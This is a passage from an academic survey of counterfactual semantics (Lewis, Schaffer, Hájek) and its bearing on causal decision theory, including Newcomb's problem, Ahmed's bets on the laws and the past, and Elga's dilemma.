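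In *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, Schwarz thinks the fourth priority was a mistake. Lewis wrote the ranking for deterministic worlds. If the bet has no influence on the coin in such a world, the coin lands as it actually did whether or not the ranking includes the fourth priority. If a change in the bet could change how the coin lands, it is not obvious that Lucky would have won. Williams disagreed in the comments on Schwarz's post. He finds it natural to say "you would have won" even when someone places the bet beside the spinning coin and their breath disturbs the air. But he can also make the sentence sound wrong by first observing that there would have been a fifty-fifty chance of losing.

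Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that the sentence is false. If we go back to just before the bet, change it, and let events unfold, a truly random coin may land either way. On this view, people think otherwise because chance is rarely so conspicuous in everyday life. Schaffer has good evidence against this view. We say that Lucky would have won if he had changed his bet, but only that he might have won if he had swatted the coin in mid-air. A general blindness to chance would not explain this difference.

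### Counting only what the antecedent does not affect

Schaffer's explanation is that swatting the coin affects how it lands and betting does not. To repair the ranking, he returns to the four priorities of 1979, without quasi-miracles, and adds to the second and fourth the condition that match counts only in regions causally independent of whether the antecedent holds. If an outcome depends on the antecedent, we should expect it to vary with the antecedent, so that variation is hardly a mark of dissimilarity.

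In the button case, whether the future is peaceful depends on whether Nixon presses the button. So the peaceful futures of w3 and w4 no longer count towards their similarity to the actual world, but the miracles that secured them still count against it. The past does not depend on the pressing, so w1's match with the actual past still counts, and w1 comes out closest. The same reasoning covers the beetle case. The world where the signal dies and the box vanishes still has its extra miracle, and the perfect match it gains no longer counts, so the result does not depend on how far the traces spread.

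The same condition deals with the other cases. Elga's world matches ours only after the time of the cracking, so that match doesn't count towards similarity, while the past match of the world Lewis wanted still does. Fred might have flipped all tails, because all-tails worlds are as close as any others. Lucky would have won, because the fall of Morgenbesser's coin counts towards similarity but the loss of the bet does not. The repair even handles Kment's time machine. The traveller's arrival in 1600 depends on the dial, so it need not stay fixed when we suppose a different setting.

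Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, lists several related theories that hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence. Kment counts a shared fact toward similarity only if it has the same explanation in both worlds. This also excludes the peace in w3, where there is no war because the signal died, not because nobody pressed the button.

Loewenstein objects that Schaffer's reason for the condition fails where chance is involved. Suppose Susan tosses a fair coin, it lands heads, and we ask what would have happened if Lucky had tossed it instead. The result depends causally on the toss, but the chance of heads is the same whoever tosses. We then have no reason to expect a different result, so we cannot use Schaffer's argument to justify ignoring a match. Schaffer himself mentions another difficulty, which is that Lucky's words send out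 sound waves that slightly disturb the coin. People who become aware of this tend to withdraw the judgement that Lucky would have won. This confirms that ideas about causation guide the judgement, but it also means that very little of what happens after a bet is strictly independent of it.

The best-known worry about appealing to causal independence is circularity. Lewis wanted to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals, so that, roughly, the pressing causes the war if there would have been no war without it. If we need to know what the pressing causes before we can say which worlds are closest, the analysis assumes what it was meant to explain. Some philosophers who favour causal independence, including Dorothy Edgington and Stephen Barker, conclude that we should stop analysing causation this way. Paul Noordhof suggested using probabilistic independence instead, but Schaffer replies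 that Lucky's chance of winning is one half whichever way he bets, so his loss would also count as independent of his bet.

Schaffer thinks we can accept the circle. The arrangement of events can still settle both the causal facts and the counterfactual ones. We only have to give up on defining one concept and then using it to define the other, and Schaffer doubts that concepts have definitions anyway. Each concept can still help explain the other. This is a reasonable defence of Schaffer's own position, but it gives up the reduction Lewis wanted. The circle does no harm in the button case, since everyone agrees about what the wire does. But where people disagree about what causes what, the repaired ranking will give each side the counterfactuals it already accepts.

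### Chances in place of similarity

Hájek does not want to repair the ranking, partly because of a problem with its second priority. Suppose you did not click your fingers last year. Lewis's ranking implies that if you had clicked them at some time during the year, you would have done it at the last possible moment, because the later the click, the longer the world matches ours perfectly. It likewise implies that if a radioactive atom that did not decay last year had decayed during the year, it would have done so in the final second, although that is the least probable second.

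Hájek proposes that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when the chance of C given A was 1 at a time t shortly, but not too shortly, before A. In symbols, ch<sub>t</sub>(C | A) = 1. The gap leaves Nixon time to get to the button, as the transition does in Analysis 1. Hájek suggests that we usually imagine a moment when the antecedent had its best chance of coming true, such as the height of the Cold War during Nixon's presidency.

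If the button and the rockets cannot fail, the chance of a holocaust given the pressing is 1, and Fine's counterfactual is true no matter how much a peaceful future would resemble ours. If the signal has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the counterfactual is false, but it is true that a holocaust would have been 90 per cent probable. Morgenbesser's counterfactual is also false, because just before the bet the coin had only a one-half chance of landing tails.

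The deterministic world w0 is less straightforward. Some philosophers think that every chance in such a world is 0 or 1. On that view, the chance that Nixon presses the button is 0, and it is unclear what chance anything could have given that he presses it. Hájek leaves room for other chances under determinism, such as those of statistical mechanics. But these presumably leave a minute chance that the molecules in the wire move in a way that stops the signal, and then the counterfactual is not strictly true even with Lewis's faultless machinery.

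Hájek accepts that, on his account, most of the counterfactuals people assert are false. For example, "If you had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false because there was some chance that an updraught would lift the cup or that somebody would catch it. Hájek replies that many of these counterfactuals are approximately true, because the chance of the consequent given the antecedent is very close to 1. Similarly, we say that France is hexagonal, and may even believe it, when this is only close enough for our purposes.

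Hannes Leitgeb avoids this problem by requiring only that the chance be very high. But then we can't infer that all of several events would have happened from the fact that each of them would have. Suppose that pressing the button would give each of a thousand rockets an independent 99.9 per cent chance of launching, and that this is high enough. Then it is true of each rocket that it would have launched, but the chance that all of them would have launched is only about 37 per cent. The inference remains valid if the chance must be 1, as Hájek requires.

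Whether approximate truth is good enough depends on what we want from counterfactuals, but it does preserve the contrast that Fine's example relies on. If the machinery is nearly perfect, then on Hájek's account "there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is very nearly true, while "everything would have gone on as before" is far from true.

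## What the dispute means for causal decision theory

People use counterfactuals to help decide what to do, by asking what would happen if they took each option. Causal decision theory turns this habit into a rule, which is a good guide only if the counterfactuals have the right truth values.

### Choosing by counterfactuals

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the theory its simplest form in 1978, refining an idea of Stalnaker's. For each possible outcome O of an option A, take the probability that O would result if you chose A, and multiply it by the value you place on O. The sum is the expected value of A:

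U(A) = Σ<sub>O</sub> P(if A, then O) × V(O)

Causal decision theory recommends choosing an option with the highest U. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, instead uses the probability of O given A, which measures how strongly your choosing A would indicate O, whether or not choosing A would help cause O.

Lewis's 1981 version introduces the counterfactuals earlier. As Sandgren and Williamson (2020) explain in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, it starts from "dependency hypotheses", which are sets of counterfactuals stating what outcome each option would bring about. You value an option by averaging its outcomes over the hypotheses, weighted by how probable you find each hypothesis. Both versions need counterfactuals that do not backtrack, and McNamara (2024) notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that causal decision theorists nearly always rely on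 Lewis's 1979 account of them.

If causal decision theorists relied on offhand similarity, their theory could recommend pressing the button. Suppose Nixon is certain that the button works and that he won't press it. He values pressing it with a holocaust at −1,000,000, pressing it without one at +1, and not pressing it at 0. By offhand similarity, the closest worlds where he presses it have no holocaust, so pressing is worth +1 and he should do it. By Lewis's ranking, the closest worlds where he presses it are like w1, where the holocaust follows, so pressing is worth −1,000,000 and he shouldn't do it.

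In the first calculation, Nixon is right about how the machinery works, but the result depends on his certainty that he won't press the button. If he does press it, the closest world where he presses it is the actual one, and that world has a war. So if he gives pressing a probability of p, the value of pressing is (1 − p) − 1,000,000p, which is negative once p exceeds about one in a million. Under offhand similarity, causal decision theory therefore recommends pressing the button only if Nixon is practically certain that he won't.

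### Newcomb's problem and the fixed past

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard test case for causal decision theory. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

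If the past is fixed, the opaque box would contain the same amount whatever you did. Let q be your probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so you should take both. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adds an argument that many people find compelling. If you could see into the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, so you may as well take both without looking.

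A backtracking reading of the counterfactuals gives the opposite result. If you took only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 990,000 and taking both has an expected value of 11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same figures. Terence Horgan read the counterfactuals this way in 1981, but Arif Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, denies that a theory built on this reading should be called causal.

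Fine's case has no predictor, and Nixon should not press the button on either causal or evidential decision theory. The case matters for causal decision theory because it helps settle which counterfactuals go into the theory's formula for expected utility. Lewis's similarity ranking was meant to make the button counterfactual true while holding the past fixed, and the fixed past supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Elga's egg example casts doubt on whether the ranking succeeds, but most of the debate about decisions assumes that it does.

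### A bet on the laws and a bet on the past

Even if the ranking succeeds, it needs a small miracle to keep the past fixed. Under determinism, if you had chosen otherwise, a law would have been broken. McNamara repeats Dorr's example of how odd this is. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, which is true, and he is debating Nancy, who thinks it has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception and Frank would have spent his whole career defending a mistake.

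Ahmed used two bets to turn this oddity into an argument against causal decision theory. The first concerns L, a set of deterministic laws that you are almost certain is true. The second concerns P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that you will now lower your hand. McNamara gives the payoffs for the first bet, and Ahmed gives those for the second.

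| Bet | Option | Payoff if the proposition is true | Payoff if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the laws (L) | Bet on L | $1 | $0 |
| On the laws (L) | Bet against L | $0 | $1 |
| On the past (P) | Raise your hand | $10 | −$1 |
| On the past (P) | Lower your hand | $1 | −$10 |

The first bet is a challenge to the assumption that the laws would have been broken if you had acted differently. You should obviously bet on L, since you are confident that it is true and can do nothing to affect it. But if the assumption is right, then whenever L is true, a miracle would have made it false if you had bet differently. So if you bet on L and won, you would also have won by betting against it, and if you bet against L and lost, you would also have lost by betting on it. Betting against L would therefore do no worse if L is true, and better if L is false.

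Suppose, for example, that you give L a probability of 99 per cent, that you are equally likely to bet either way, and that if L is false, it would be false whichever bet you took. Then betting on L is worth 49.5 cents, because you would win only if L is true and you are in fact going to bet on it. Betting against L is worth 50.5 cents.

Ahmed uses the second bet to attack the assumption that the past would stay the same. If q is your probability for P and the past is fixed, raising your hand is worth 11q − 1 dollars and lowering it is worth 11q − 10, so raising it is $9 better whatever q is. But you are certain of determinism, so you know that if you raise your hand, P is false and you lose $1, and that if you lower it, P is true and you win $1. Ahmed argues that raising your hand amounts to betting at ten to one that a law of nature will be broken in the next few minutes, when you are certain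 that none will be. He could get the same kind of result without strict determinism by adjusting the payoffs, for example if the laws made the link between the past and your choice only 80 per cent reliable.

Ahmed reports that everyone asked about the second bet, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. Schwarz doesn't share this preference. The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* argues that the ancient state of the world is in effect a prediction of what you will do, and that you can no more change it than you can change what Newcomb's predictor did yesterday. Schwarz also suspects that the way the bet is presented misleads people. If whoever offers it settles it by watching your hand, the payoff depends on your hand, and causal decision theory also recommends lowering it. These are good reasons for a two-boxer to distrust the usual reaction to the second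 bet, but they don't help with the first bet, on which Schwarz agrees with Ahmed.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very wide class can both recommend two-boxing and give the sensible answer about the laws. A causal decision theorist who hopes to do both would therefore need a repair outside that class. In these theories, you suppose that you take an option and calculate its expected value using the probabilities of everything on that supposition. You may suppose it counterfactually, as if you had learned it, or in some way that nobody has yet thought of, as long as the supposed option gets a probability of 1.

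Elga describes two problems in which you have the same beliefs and options. In both, you think that a deterministic theory, D, is probably true. In the first problem, you affirm D by raising your hand and deny it by not raising it, and you care only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods. In the second, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You strongly want H to be true and slightly prefer not to raise your hand. The second problem is Newcomb's problem with the laws as the predictor. The truth of H corresponds to the million, and not raising your hand corresponds to taking both boxes.

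Write P<sub>raise</sub> for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P<sub>not</sub> for your probabilities on the supposition that you don't. The proof needs four steps:

1. P<sub>raise</sub>(D) is no greater than P<sub>raise</sub>(H), because if D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true.
2. P<sub>raise</sub>(H) is no greater than P<sub>not</sub>(H). Otherwise, if you cared enough about H, you would raise your hand in the second problem, which is the equivalent of taking one box.
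3. P<sub>not</sub>(H) is no greater than P<sub>not</sub>(not-D), because if H is true and you don't raise your hand, D must be false.
4. P<sub>not</sub>(not-D) is less than P<sub>raise</sub>(D), because otherwise you would have no reason to prefer affirming D in the first problem.

Together, these make P<sub>raise</sub>(D) less than itself, which is impossible. So no single way of supposing an option gives both the sensible bet on the laws and two-boxing when the prediction is based on those laws. This is not a problem for evidential decision theorists, because they take one box anyway. Elga, a causal decision theorist, thinks each way out has defenders and drawbacks, and does not choose between them.

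### Changing the semantics of counterfactuals

Gallow wants to keep both the laws and the past. On this view, if you had chosen otherwise, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Under determinism, the laws and the initial conditions together entail that you chose as you actually did. Gallow therefore rejects the principle that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. As Schwarz summarises the view in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a counterfactual is true when some correct causal model yields the consequent once we set the antecedent to true in it. Like Schaffer's repair, this account holds fixed what the antecedent does not causally influence.

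This means giving up a form of inference that people constantly use, including when they combine several consequences of the same supposition. Hawthorne used it against quasi-miracles, and Hájek was careful to preserve it. Without it, there may be no possible world in which everything that would be true if you took an option is true. Schwarz had already asked in a 2014 post, *Decision-making under determinism*, how anyone could assign a value to such an outcome.

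Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offer two ways for causal decision theory to recommend the sensible bet on the laws. One is to admit impossible worlds, so that the closest world where you bet otherwise has our laws and our past, although no possible world has both. The ranking must then treat further contradictions as making a world less close. Otherwise, the closest world where you bet against L might also be one where you bet on it. The other way is to treat the bet as being about the laws of the actual world, which would still be that world's laws if you had acted differently. This avoids impossible worlds, but its defenders have to deny that anyone can make a genuine decision about L under the other reading.

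Neither proposal deals with the bet on the past. Suppose a physicist also tells you that L determines that you will not bet on L. You are then sure to lose if you bet on L, but causal decision theory still recommends the bet with the laws held fixed and your confidence in L unchanged. Williamson and Sandgren therefore add the "selective" theory from their earlier paper. Before calculating, you disregard any combination of an option and a state of the world that you know would violate the laws. In Ahmed's bet on the past, the remaining outcomes are −$1 for raising your hand and +$1 for lowering it. The selective theory also gives up the rule that you should take the option that does better in every state. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts whether it still supports two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

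### Letting the past vary

Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ in microscopic details. On this view, you should bet on L and lower your hand in Ahmed's second bet. You should presumably still take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem, because whether the box contains a million dollars is not a microscopic detail. But in Elga's second problem, where the prize depends on the exact state of the world in 1900, Dorr's approach supports the equivalent of taking one box.

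The same difficulty then arises for the past instead of the laws. In an example of Gallow's, you are certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c. One bet pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise. The other pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. If you take the first bet, you get $10, but if you had taken the second, the initial conditions would have been different and you would have got $11. If you take the second bet, you get $1, but if you had taken the first, the initial conditions would have been different and you would have got nothing. Either way the second bet comes out better, although you are certain that it pays only $1.

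Dorr defends his view by arguing that such situations are too outlandish for us to trust our judgements about them. This is somewhat persuasive, since hardly anyone has views about the exact positions of particles in the distant past, whereas physicists do have views about the laws. But Williamson and Sandgren point out that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and causal decision theorists still rely on it. Schwarz has a different worry. Lowering your hand in Ahmed's second bet doesn't bring about the ancient state that you are glad of, so it is unclear why that state should count in favour of lowering it.

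### Changing the decision theory, or its context

Kment argues that causal decision theory can't avoid any trouble with counterfactuals by looking only at what each option causes. Suppose you and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses one. You are certain that Mary will press hers later today. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to do so, because it will happen anyway. Counterfactuals give the right result here, unlike facts about causes alone.

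Kment's own theory instead holds fixed all the facts that your decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. You evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with those facts. The theory amounts to evidential decision theory if you think those facts already determine your action, and to causal decision theory if you think they leave it open. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average of the two. The theory gives sensible results for both of Ahmed's bets, although Kment thinks that betting on L is not always right. But it differs from standard causal decision theory on some Newcomb problems, and Kment has to restrict the dominance principle used to justify two-boxing.

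Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, keeps causal decision theory and questions how Elga's proof applies to it. The proof uses the same probabilities in both problems. But as you move towards a choice, you become more confident that you will make it, and so more confident that the laws predicted it. The different prizes can therefore lead you towards raising your hand in the first problem and keeping it down in the second, so that your probabilities in the two problems differ by the time you act. If you faced both problems at once, you would add the payoffs together, and the result would usually not be a Newcomb problem. Fusco acknowledges that this account lets the prizes influence what you believe, though only through your beliefs about what you will do.

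Others doubt that these cases call for advice. James Joyce has argued that problems like the bet on the past are not the kind of decision to which two-boxing reasoning applies, and Schwarz is inclined to say that there is no fact about what you should do in either bet. Ahmed answers that decision theory ought to apply to the choices people actually face, whether or not the past determines them. That seems right for the bet on the laws at least, since we can surely ask a physicist who believes a deterministic theory whether it is true.

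On McNamara's account, what stays fixed depends on the context. Each context makes certain questions salient, and those questions must have the same answers in the closest world where you act differently as in the actual world. With Morgenbesser's coin, the salient question is how the coin landed, so we keep the result and Lucky would have won. When Frank debates with Nancy, the salient question is whether the law is true, so a glass of water makes no difference to whether it is. McNamara argues that a causal decision theory built on such counterfactuals gives sensible advice about both of Ahmed's bets. But this approach no longer uses a single ranking of worlds for every decision, so someone has to say which questions are salient in each. Elga, who had briefly considered a similar approach, thought this would be hardest for choices that combine a bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem about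 the past.
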